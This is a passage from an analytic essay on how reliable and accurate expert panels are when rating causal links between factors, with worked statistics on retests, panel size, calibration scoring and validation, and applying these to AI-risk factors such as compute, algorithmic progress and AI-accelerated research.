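|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klintwall and colleagues | 231, online | Minutes | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Kaariniemi and colleagues | 21, interviewed | Within a week | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Reichert and colleagues | 100, interviewed | One week | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Reliability for single links did not fall with the longer gap between ratings. Interviewers can clear up misunderstandings, which may have offset the effect of the extra time, but the studies also differed in their patients and questions.

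Two more studies suggest what makes ratings steadier. In *Perceived causal symptom network of adolescent mental health issues* (Bångstad, Fellman and colleagues, 2023), 55 adolescents completed a survey twice in two weeks. The network that averaged all their answers was reliable, but the individual networks were not. In *An adaptation of Perceived Causal Networks for Children and Adolescents (PECAN-CA)*, 75 young people with some social anxiety rated the links between their symptoms in one past social situation, then rated them again immediately and four weeks later. The correlations for overall influence were between 0.89 and 0.95, and people who chose fewer symptoms were more consistent. The correlations may be high partly because a past situation can't change between rounds.

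Patients experience their symptoms every day, whereas most AI experts know the link between racing and regulation from reading and argument, which could make their ratings less consistent. But many of them have defended a position in public for years and may repeat it from habit, which would make their ratings more consistent but no more accurate. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 for single links is a reasonable first guess for an AI panel, but nobody has measured it.

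Evidence from other professions doesn't help much in estimating how consistent AI risk experts are. Ashton (2000) reviewed retests in which professionals rated cases like those in their everyday work, nearly all from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability differed between these fields, and between repeats within one session and repeats days or months later. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a finding that weather forecasters are far more consistent than stockbrokers. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and AI risk experts don't get feedback like that.

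The seven software consultants were inconsistent even though they got feedback in their ordinary work. Their two estimates for the same task had a correlation of 0.7, and the higher estimate was on average 71% above the lower one. One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours and later estimated the same task at 30. The study found no clear sign that more accurate consultants were more consistent, although seven people are too few to settle this. Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that someone who answers "10 hours" to every question is perfectly consistent but useless as an estimator.

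There appears to be no published retest of a panel that rated influence for cross-impact analysis, MICMAC, DEMATEL or fuzzy cognitive mapping, in which people draw factors and give a weight to each arrow between them. The Iranian studies of AI used checks that need only one round of ratings. For fuzzy cognitive mapping, *Transparency and Reproducibility in Participatory Systems Modelling* (Olazabal, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) addresses reproducibility through good interview practice, because interviewees understand the terms differently and analysts bring their own biases. Better interviews may well make ratings steadier, but measuring the improvement would require a retest.

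### Why totals are steadier than single ratings

In all three studies in the table, people rated a symptom's overall influence more consistently across the two rounds than they rated its individual links. Klintwall and colleagues suggest that people tended to pick the same problem as a strong cause both times but changed their minds about what it caused. An AI expert might similarly be sure that racing matters but unsure whether it matters more for capability or for safety spending.

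It's tempting to explain this by saying that random errors cancel in a total. They do, but so do the real differences between links, so cancelling alone doesn't raise the correlation. Suppose that the variation in one expert's ratings has three sources:

- her general view of how influential each factor is, 15%
- her settled view of each particular pair, 45%
- noise that changes from round to round, 40%

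The first two stay the same, so the retest correlation for single ratings is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60. With twelve factors, an active sum adds up eleven ratings. Her general view of the factor pushes all eleven the same way, so its share of the variance grows 11² = 121 times. The other two sources vary from cell to cell and grow only 11 times. The retest correlation for active sums is then

(121 × 0.15 + 11 × 0.45) / (121 × 0.15 + 11 × 0.45 + 11 × 0.40) = 23.1 / 27.5 = 0.84

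If experts had no general view, and their settled views of individual pairs accounted for 60% of the variation, the sums would correlate at 6.6 / 11 = 0.60, no higher than the correlation for single ratings.

Totals are steadier because experts have a stable general view of each factor. That view may reflect knowledge or a halo effect, and either makes active sums more repeatable. A team that reports 0.84 for its active sums should also report the share of variation that rows and columns explain, so readers can see how much of the steadiness may come from general impressions.

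When quantities are added up, some of the errors cancel, which helps because people judge a total's error relative to the total. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each consultant's estimates for the six repeated tasks, the typical gap between the first and second estimate fell from 50% to 36%. But a large error on one task can still leave a large error in the total. The consultant whose estimate for one task fell from 80 hours to 30 had a total that fell from 112 to 72. Similarly, when a ranking is close, changing a single rating by one point can put a different factor first.

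### How many raters a panel needs

Measuring agreement between experts takes only one round of ratings. The simplest measure is the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same links, averaged over every pair of experts on the panel. Counting how often two experts give the same answer is misleading when most cells are empty. If two experts each mark 20% of the links at random, they agree by chance about whether a link exists in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the cells. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above 68% by the remaining 32%. If the experts agree in 80% of the cells, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

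Panels care more about their average than about any two members. If r is the average correlation between two experts, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k experts:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the expected correlation between the panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of people.

Many studies report Cronbach's alpha instead, which for a panel of raters is an estimate of the same quantity. Ten raters can have an alpha of 0.85, as a group of clinicians did in one study, and that sounds like close agreement. Turning the formula round gives the correlation between two of them:

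r = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha) = 0.85 / (10 − 9 × 0.85) = 0.36

So two of these raters would agree only modestly, and alpha is high largely because there are ten of them. With thirty raters, alpha reaches 0.77 even if r is only 0.10. A study that reports alpha should also give the number of raters, so that readers can do this calculation.

The formula also shows how many experts a panel needs.

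| Correlation between two experts | Experts needed for a reliability of 0.80 | Experts needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.36 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |

A team can run a pilot with five or six experts, calculate r, and use the table to estimate how many more to recruit. The table gives the number of experts needed per link, so if each expert rates only a third of the links, the panel has to be three times as large.

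Readers should also check what a reported alpha measures. In test design, alpha shows how well the questions in a test go together. If a team enters the links as the questions and the experts as the people taking the test, alpha rises when experts who rate one link high also rate the others high. For example, if one of two experts rates every link 3 and the other rates every link 1, alpha is 1 even though they disagree on every link. To measure agreement between experts, the team has to enter the experts as the questions.

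A team that measures both retest consistency and agreement between experts can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.36, and each expert's ratings correlate at 0.60 with her own a month later. Noise in both sets of ratings lowers the correlation between them, so dividing it by the retest correlation estimates how closely the experts' settled views match, here 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. If each expert had instead repeated her ratings almost perfectly, the 0.36 would reflect real differences of opinion, which the panel should discuss.

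An averaged network can therefore be reliable even when the individual ones aren't. With twelve such experts, the variance of the noise in the average falls to a twelfth, and retesting the panel would give a correlation of about 0.92 between its two sets of average ratings. A new panel of twelve would bring different personal views, so its average ratings would correlate less closely with the first panel's, at 0.87.

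### Agreement that comes from a shared mistake

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything experts have in common as signal. Statisticians call the part of a score that stays the same the "true score", but it can include errors. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* (2006) gives the example of a test whose markers mistakenly count the practice questions, which nearly everyone gets right. This raises nearly everyone's mark by the same amount, and the theory counts the extra points as part of the true score.

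A bias that all the experts share also raises the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for a panel. Suppose the correlation between any two experts is 0.36 in each of two panels. In panel A, all of the agreement comes from knowledge of the real links. In panel B, 0.16 comes from knowledge and 0.20 from a shared bias.

| | Panel A: knowledge only | Panel B: knowledge and shared bias |
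|---|---|---|
| Reliability with 8 experts | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of their average with the truth | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reliability with 100 experts | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of their average with the truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Nobody could use the ratings to tell the two panels apart, even with a retest. Recruiting 92 more experts makes panel A's average almost perfect but barely improves panel B's average, whose correlation with the truth can never exceed 0.67.

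Comparing groups of experts who are unlikely to share the same biases can reveal some of those biases. If engineers agree closely with engineers and lawyers with lawyers, but the two groups agree much less with each other, at least one profession has shared habits of thought that its members can't see. The comparison would still miss a bias that both professions got from the same newspapers.

### Telling noise from a justified change of mind

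When an expert changes a rating between rounds, the team has to decide whether to count the change as an inconsistency. Grimstad and Jørgensen count a difference as inconsistent only if the person had the same information both times. That condition is easier to meet with software tasks than with AI.

An AI team could ask experts why their ratings changed. Reichert and colleagues attributed 50% of the inconsistencies between patients' two interviews to varying symptoms and 26% to the method, so half of what looks like unreliability may be real change within only a week. But people are often wrong about what influenced their judgments, as the students who rated the Belgian lecturer were, and "my symptoms changed" is an easy explanation to give. The team should accept a change as justified only if the expert can name something specific that happened or that she learned between the rounds, such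 as an incident, law or test result. She should give her second rating before she sees the first, or she may adjust it to avoid looking inconsistent.

Patterns across the panel also help separate noise from real developments, because noise moves ratings in both directions, while a real development should move most of them the same way. Suppose nine of twelve experts change their rating of a link, and eight of them raise it. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. In a matrix of 132 links, about five would show such a split by chance, so the team should look for links where the experts also give the same reason. Even then, the whole panel may have overreacted to one dramatic story.

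A team that expects to repeat its survey every six months can measure the noise separately by running a short retest after two weeks. Suppose the correlation with the first survey is 0.65 after two weeks and 0.50 after six months. The experts' views will have changed little in two weeks, so the gap between 0.65 and 1 is mostly noise. Dividing 0.50 by 0.65 gives 0.77, an estimate of the correlation between the experts' settled views at the start and six months later. Those views have shifted, but less than one would conclude from the 0.50 alone.

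The questionnaire can also include past causal links, which can't have changed between the two ratings. Experts could rate how strongly plane crashes affected aviation rules between 1990 and 2010, or how strongly racing affected AI safety spending in 2024. If their ratings of these links change as much as their ratings of current ones, the changes are probably noise. The past links aren't a perfect baseline, because experts may learn new facts about 2024 or see it differently after later events.

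Some ratings will change for reasons other than carelessness or news. Vogel and colleagues doubt that a correlation close to 1 between repeated ratings is realistic, because thinking about causes may change how people see them, and they know of no agreed threshold for an acceptable correlation. Explaining a mechanism in the first round could likewise change how AI experts see it, and their second answers may be better.

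If an expert gives a checkable reason for changing a rating, the team should use the new rating and publish its date; otherwise it should average her two ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two rounds raises a retest correlation from 0.60 to 0.75, so the average is more reliable than the latest rating alone.

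## Testing whether the ratings are correct

Checking whether a panel's ratings are correct requires evidence from outside the panel, and hardly anyone has done this for cross-impact analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. Koessler and Schuett saw theoretical reasons to expect cross-impact analysis to be accurate (for example, it makes forecasters consider how events affect one another), but they "could not find empirical studies" that tested its accuracy.

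In one long-term test of Delphi, a panel considered 18 possible developments in the American mental health profession over 30 years and was right about whether 14 of them would happen. But these were forecasts of single events, and a panel can correctly predict both more AI racing and more regulation while being wrong about whether one affects the other.

Newer work on cross-impact analysis does not seem to have filled the gap. Roponen and Salo applied their method to how 3D printing might change the Finnish military over 15 years, and Ross and Ross's simulated panel looked ahead to 2050, so nobody can compare either set of results with events for a long time. The existing evidence comes from autism care, a student thesis, a model of global risks and a German fishery, and none of it concerns AI.

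### Comparing ratings with data

Deserno, Borsboom and colleagues (2020), in *Highways to happiness for autistic adults*, asked 29 Dutch clinicians how strongly 34 factors in the lives of autistic adults cause one another. The clinicians, who had worked with autistic people for 14 years on average, rated factors such as depressed mood, reduced social insight and problems with relationships on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("strong cause"). Rating every pair in both directions would have taken 1,122 ratings, so the team split the factors into three overlapping sets of 13 or 14 and gave each set to nine or ten clinicians, which cut the number to 374.

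The team compared the ratings with self-report questionnaires that 323 autistic adults had completed for an earlier study. From these it had calculated a partial correlation for each pair of factors, which measures how closely two factors are related when the other factors are held constant statistically. The software set the weakest partial correlations to zero. Partial correlations have no direction, so the team averaged the clinicians' ratings for the two directions of each pair before comparing.

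| Pairs compared | Correlation between ratings and self-reports |
|---|---|
| All rated pairs | 0.43 |
| Pairs with a link in both networks | 0.73 |
| Of these, positive links only | 0.62 |
| Of these, negative links only | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.73 is higher than the separate figures for positive and negative links because it also reflects whether the clinicians got the sign right. Suppose six links have true strengths of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and an expert rates every negative link −5 and every positive link +5. Her ratings have a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, even though she knows nothing about which links are strong. The separate figures, 0.57 and 0.62, are better measures of how well the clinicians judged strength.

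The signs nearly always matched. Deserno and colleagues report 96% in their text, but their table shows a match for 80 of 85 links, or 94%. Many of these signs are easy to guess, such as that depressed mood reduces well-being. The rating scale also had no negative numbers, and the team does not explain how some of the averages became negative. If the researchers chose the signs based on what the factors mean, the match shows little about the clinicians' judgment. AI experts would find signs harder to judge, because they disagree about basic ones, such as whether rules slow a race or speed it up.

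The clinicians did worst at ruling links out. About two thirds of the pairs had no link in the self-reports, but the clinicians' average rating was never exactly 0 for any pair. This is partly because a single clinician answering 1 lifts the average above 0. It is also partly because the software can report a partial correlation of zero when a link is too weak to detect in 323 people. For this reason, Deserno and colleagues regard 0.43 as a lower bound.

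However, the 0.73 leaves out every pair for which the clinicians reported an effect and the data showed none. Such mistakes add false links to a panel's matrix, so the 0.43 is more relevant to a team deciding which cells to fill. Random noise in the ratings explains little of the shortfall. The three groups' averages had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.85, and correcting for a reliability of 0.85 raises the correlation only to 0.43 / √0.85 = 0.47.

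The self-reports are not a perfect standard either. Two factors can have a partial correlation because an unmeasured factor affects both. Holding a shared effect constant can also create a correlation between its causes. If racing and weak regulation both cause incidents, then among years with equally many incidents, those with little racing will tend to have weak regulation, even if neither influences the other.

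The comparison also can't show whether the clinicians got the direction of influence right, because it averages the two ratings for each pair. A pair rated 8 one way and 0 the other averages 4, the same as a pair rated 4 both ways. A clinician who reversed every link would have received the same score as one who got every direction right. This is the most serious gap for a panel that wants to find drivers, because reversing every link swaps each factor's active and passive sums.

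Deserno and colleagues also asked the clinicians which three factors they would treat first to improve a patient's well-being. Sixteen replied, and they most often chose depressed mood, which was also the most central factor in the network built from the ratings. But the clinicians could see that network when they chose, so the match is only weak evidence that the network is correct.

AI experts would probably do worse on the same kind of test, because the clinicians had met many patients with and without a given problem and could compare them.

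### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When there are no data to check the ratings against, a team can test the experts instead. The best-known procedure is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, which Lyly explains and applies in the thesis on delayed graduations. The team asks each expert 8 to 20 calibration questions along with the questions it cares about. The calibration questions should be close to the real topic and hard to answer from memory.

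For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle, and a high value. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value, and a 5% chance of being above the high value. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

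The calibration score measures how far she departs from this pattern. If r is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share, the team calculates

I = the sum over the four intervals of r × ln(r / p)

which is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. With q questions, the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of 2 × q × I at least this large by bad luck. The team reads that probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

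| Expert | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert C is overconfident. Her ranges should have missed 2 of the 20 true answers but missed 8. Teams usually give no weight to an expert who scores below about 0.01, so her answers would not count in the combined result.

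An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If experts A and B have information scores of 0.5 and 1.0, their weights are 0.50 and 0.62, so B gets 55% of the total weight even though A is better calibrated.

Testing experts with calibration questions assumes that people who judge known quantities well will also judge unknown ones well. This assumption is reasonable when the calibration questions resemble the real ones, but weaker when the calibration questions are about facts, such as how many AI laws a country passed last year, and the real questions are about what causes what.

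### A small test of cross-impact ratings

Lyly's thesis is one of the few attempts to give experts calibration questions about cross-impacts as well as quantities. Its experts were five third-year students from different degree programmes. Each answered eight calibration questions of each kind, then 66 questions about the coming academic year.

For the second set of eight, Lyly used Finnish official and university statistics to calculate the true multiplier for pairs of events. The students answered with ratings from −3 to +3, each of which stands for a range of multipliers. Lyly expected 60% of these ranges to contain the true multiplier, an easier standard than the 90% expected for quantities.

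The students still scored worse on cross-impacts than on quantities. Under the strict 90% standard, only two of the five would have passed the threshold of 0.01. Lyly concluded that their probabilities were quite reliable but their cross-impact ratings needed critical scrutiny.

A test with five students and eight questions is too small to be conclusive. With eight questions nobody can score above 0.69, because 5% of eight answers isn't a whole number, and Lyly points out that a score of about 0.54 was very good. Luck also has a large effect. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time will miss two or more of eight answers in 19% of tests, while one whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time will miss one or none in 11% of tests. None of the students had worked in epidemiology, economics or university management, and they guessed that the questions with known answers were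 there to test them.

Multipliers don't show the direction of causation, so a student who knew that infections and online courses rise together would have passed without knowing which caused the other. Testing experts' causal ratings would require calibration questions about measured effects, for example from experiments.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

The students' first cross-impact ratings also contradicted each other. Lyly's software could not find probabilities for the 81 possible scenarios that agreed with all the ratings. This kind of check needs no outside data, because if the ratings can't all be true, at least one must be wrong.

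Gordon's check, which gives the lowest and highest possible value of one conditional probability, can miss such contradictions because it looks at only one pair of events at a time. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.5 each to a national AI law, a voluntary pact between developers and an international treaty. She thinks any one of them would make the others largely unnecessary, so she puts the probability of each, given any one of the others, at 0.1. Every pair passes Gordon's check, which allows any value from 0 to 1 here.

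Even so, the three judgments can't all be correct. With three events at 0.5 each, the expected number that happen is 1.5. Each pair happens together with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the expected number of pairs is 0.15. The number of events that happen is at most one more than the number of pairs, because two events make one pair and three events make three. The expected number of events therefore can't be more than 1 + 0.15 = 1.15. The expert has to lower the probabilities of the three events or raise the probability that they happen together.

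Doing this sum for every group of three or more factors requires software. Once Roponen and Salo's method has found the scenario probabilities closest to the experts' judgments, it can calculate the multipliers that these probabilities imply. A large gap between an expert's multiplier and the implied one shows where to look for the mistake.

They describe two ways to choose which multiplier to question first. One is to pick the multiplier with the largest gap. The other is to multiply each gap by the probabilities of the two events, which gives the error in the probability that both happen, and pick the largest result. Suppose one multiplier is off by 2 for two events with a probability of 0.01 each, and another is off by 0.3 for two events with a probability of 0.5 each. The first error changes the probability that both events happen by 0.0002, and the second changes it by 0.075. A team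 with little expert time left should ask about the second multiplier.

Lyly instead resolved the contradictions by widening the students' ranges for two pairs of factors until a solution existed, which made the judgments vaguer. In the final results, the multiplier for a critical COVID-19 situation and partly online courses lay anywhere between 0.30 and 1.40, so a critical situation could make such courses much less likely or somewhat more likely. Gordon's practice of letting the participants decide what to change avoids this.

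Judgments that pass the check can still fit many different sets of scenario probabilities equally well. Eleven factors with three states each form 177,147 scenarios, but the experts give at most 495 multipliers, plus a probability for each state. Roponen and Salo's software starts by assuming the factors are independent and tends to end near the most even distribution that fits the judgments. A scenario may come out as most probable partly because of this starting point, so a team that reports it should also use the software to find the highest and lowest probabilities it could have.

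Part of the students' difficulty may come from the question itself. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments comparing six ways of asking people how closely two quantities are related. People were most accurate when they were asked directly for a correlation, and they found this easier than the other methods. Direct answers were also not prone to the mathematical contradictions that some of the other methods produced.

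According to *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, averaging several experts' judgments of a correlation generally improves accuracy much more than asking one expert in several ways, though each extra expert helps less than the last. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) systematically review such methods in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*.

These results support using several experts and simple questions on an AI panel. They don't show that people can judge causes, which is harder than judging correlations.

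### Comparing a risk network with history

For the 2013 edition of the World Economic Forum's report on global risks, more than 1,000 experts rated how likely each of 50 risks was to happen within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert also picked up to ten pairs of risks that they thought influenced each other most. Together they named 515 pairs, or 42% of the 1,225 possible.

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, tested whether these judgments help explain past events. They searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to record which of the 50 risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012, producing 7,800 entries (50 risks × 156 months). In their model, each month an inactive risk can start by itself or be set off by an active risk linked to it, and an active risk either continues or ends.

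The team adjusted the model and simpler versions of it to make the recorded history as probable as possible. The log-likelihood of each adjusted version measures how probable it makes that history. A value closer to zero means the history is more probable, and each one-point increase makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

| Model | What it takes from the experts | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | −437.1 |
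| Disconnected | How likely each risk is | −420.1 |
| Network | How likely each risk is and which risks are linked | −415.6 |

In this test, the experts' views of how likely each risk was improved the fit much more (17 points) than their views of which risks were linked (another 4.5 points). Both improvements are statistically significant. A model that recorded only whether a link existed fit just as well as one that counted how many experts had chosen each pair.

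It is unclear whether the 4.5 points came from the experts' choice of links. Unlike the disconnected model, the network model lets risks trigger each other, and it uses the experts' pairs to decide which ones can. A model with the experts' likelihoods and 515 randomly placed links would separate these two effects, but the table does not include one. If random links had also gained about 4 points, the experts' knowledge of which risks were linked would have added almost nothing.

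Another problem is that the Forum published the report in 2013, after the period that the model was meant to explain. The experts could link banking failures to government debt because they had watched it happen in the financial crisis of 2008. The team also fitted and judged the model on the same 13 years. A stronger test would check whether the links from the 2013 report improve predictions for the years that followed. The yearly reports could be used for this, and *Evolution of threats in the global risk network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, including Szymanski, 2018) studies how the network changes over time.

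The links also have no direction, so the history could not show whether the experts knew which risk drove which. Szymanski and colleagues still used the model to rank risks by how many others each would set off. The top four were severe income disparity, chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions and water supply crises. Ranking the risks by how likely the experts thought them puts the same four first. The list therefore mostly reflects the experts' opinions about likelihood, not about which risks drive others, as does the network of correlations that Kilian and colleagues drew from their survey on AI.

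### Comparing maps with what scientists know

If there is no usable history, people who have studied the system more closely can provide the standard. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, did this for pike fishing in north-western Germany. They had 218 anglers, angling-club managers and fisheries managers draw maps of what affects the pike, with a weight on each arrow. They then compared these with a reference map, averaged from maps by 17 fishery scientists, so the comparison covers causal links with a direction.

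*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), a dissertation that reprints the study, reports that the combined map of all 218 people matched the scientists' map on about 70% of the strong links. The maps of the three separate groups matched on 53% to 63%, and maps with random weights matched on about 30%. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does, by subtracting 30% and dividing by the remaining 70%, gives 0.57 for the combined map and 0.33 to 0.47 for the separate groups.

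The team also changed some of the factors at random 10,000 times and calculated what each map predicted for the others. On average, the combined map's predictions were the closest to those of the scientists' map. So the fishery's users and the scientists had broadly similar ideas of how it works, including how it would respond to changes.

Larger samples did worse than smaller ones when the team averaged everyone's map in one step, but better when it averaged the maps within each group and then took the median of the group averages. The groups had different biases, with anglers putting particular weight on the effect of fishing and both kinds of manager emphasising habitat quality. Adding more people from the same groups reinforced these biases in a plain average.

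An AI panel can combine its ratings in the same two steps. Suppose 20 engineers rate the effect of racing on incidents 3 on average, five lawyers rate it 1 and five economists rate it 1.5. The plain average is 2.4, because the engineers outnumber the others. The median of the three groups is 1.5. The median is better if the engineers share a bias, but worse if they know more about the link than the others do. The team can calculate both figures and discuss the cells where the two differ most.

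The match with the scientists does not prove that the anglers were right. Aminpour Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the scientists' map may not be the best account of the fishery. German anglers and fisheries managers must also pass a course that covers aquatic ecology and fisheries management, so they and the scientists may share some mistakes.

The participants also chose from a standard list of factors, and Aminpour Mohammadabadi doesn't know whether the results would hold where people disagree about what belongs on the list, as they do about AI risk. Anglers can also go back to the same lakes year after year and see what happens after someone restocks them, which AI risk experts can't do. Nor does AI risk have a separate group of scientists with a better-established map, because a team would invite the people who know most about the subject onto the panel.

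## Checking ratings of AI links against evidence

A team can already compare some ratings of AI links with measurements. For other links, it must use evidence from another field or wait for events, and a few will never have a past case. Sorting the matrix cells into these groups before rating starts shows which ratings the team can check.

| Link | Evidence | What a team can check |
|---|---|---|
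| Computing power → capability | Training data and test scores for hundreds of models | The size of the effect, within a wide range |
| Better algorithms → capability | The same data, and experiments that add or remove one improvement | The size of the effect at a stated scale |
| Capability → speed of AI research | Company records, mostly confidential | Whether research sped up, but hardly why |
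| Incidents → regulation | Few AI cases, long records from other fields | Forecasts, after a few years |
| Racing → safety spending | Few published figures on spending | Little, until companies publish more |
| Advanced AI → human extinction | No past cases | Only the early steps on each path |

### Computing power and capability

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers can also improve their algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability. The evidence doesn't settle whether compute or algorithmic progress matters more.

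Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the variation in test scores came from compute, algorithmic progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and the individual model. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

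*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

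Both conclusions may hold for their own data. Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data from Kaplan in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well before that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

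Mertens and colleagues also had to use outside estimates of compute for the largest closed models, and Kaplan found estimates of this kind too high for Anthropic. When they repeated the analysis without these models, compute still came first. Their result depends more on which models they use to estimate the effect of compute. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 factors of ten. Performance, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), rose by 2.5. They estimate a gain of 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, so compute would account for 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9, more than the whole gain. But for the larger half of the major developers' models, they estimate only 0.47 per tenfold increase, which gives 1.7, or about 70% of the gain.

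Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability scale. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, they compared models that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that mainly compute differed. They found that the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and that better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year even if compute stayed fixed, or about 55% of the total gain. Their range for the 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share from algorithms could be from about 18% to 91%.

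The same uncertainty affects their estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their central figure is sixfold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. The figure depends heavily on the model family, with the LLaMA 2 models implying fourfold and the LLaMA 3.1 models 20-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold, against about threefold in the older standard estimate. It uses newer data and tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute. One expert could rate the effect of algorithms on capability 2 and another could rate it 3, and both could cite good evidence.

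### Why the two effects are hard to separate

Experiments can isolate the effect of an improvement, but they also show that the effect depends on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements. To reach an easy target for predicting text, the LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a harder target, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

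A rating of "algorithms → capability" therefore has no single correct value unless the question states a level of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that a company could measure the effect properly by training models with this year's algorithms and last year's compute. In his hypothetical example, this lowers the apparent gain from about 3 times to 2.5 times.

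Compute also influences which algorithms people invent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because the runs kept growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found others that work better in small runs.

Finally, compute pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

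(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose algorithms normally become six times as efficient in a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if developers double only their training compute, effective compute doubles. If they also double their research compute, algorithms improve 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast, and the year's efficiency gain rises from 6 to 6^1.37 = 11.6. Effective compute is then 2 × 11.6 / 6 = 3.9 times what it would have been without either doubling.

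The direct effect is a doubling and the total effect is almost a quadrupling. If the panel's list includes algorithmic progress, the cell for compute's effect on capability should hold only the doubling, and the rest belongs in the cells for compute's effect on algorithms and algorithms' effect on capability. An expert who has read that "compute drives capability" may well put the total effect in that one cell. The question would be clearer if it began, "Suppose developers had twice as much compute for training, but the same amount for experiments and the same algorithms."

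Even this wording leaves some overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever more chips busy during training. Outsiders record the larger training runs as growth in compute, although much of the gain came from better software.

### A speed-up with more than one explanation

In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on AI research at Anthropic, which had been increasingly relying on its own models for that work. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR concluded that automation by AI probably accounts for the large majority of the speedup. An expert who follows the news would see more capable models followed by faster research, and rate the link 3.

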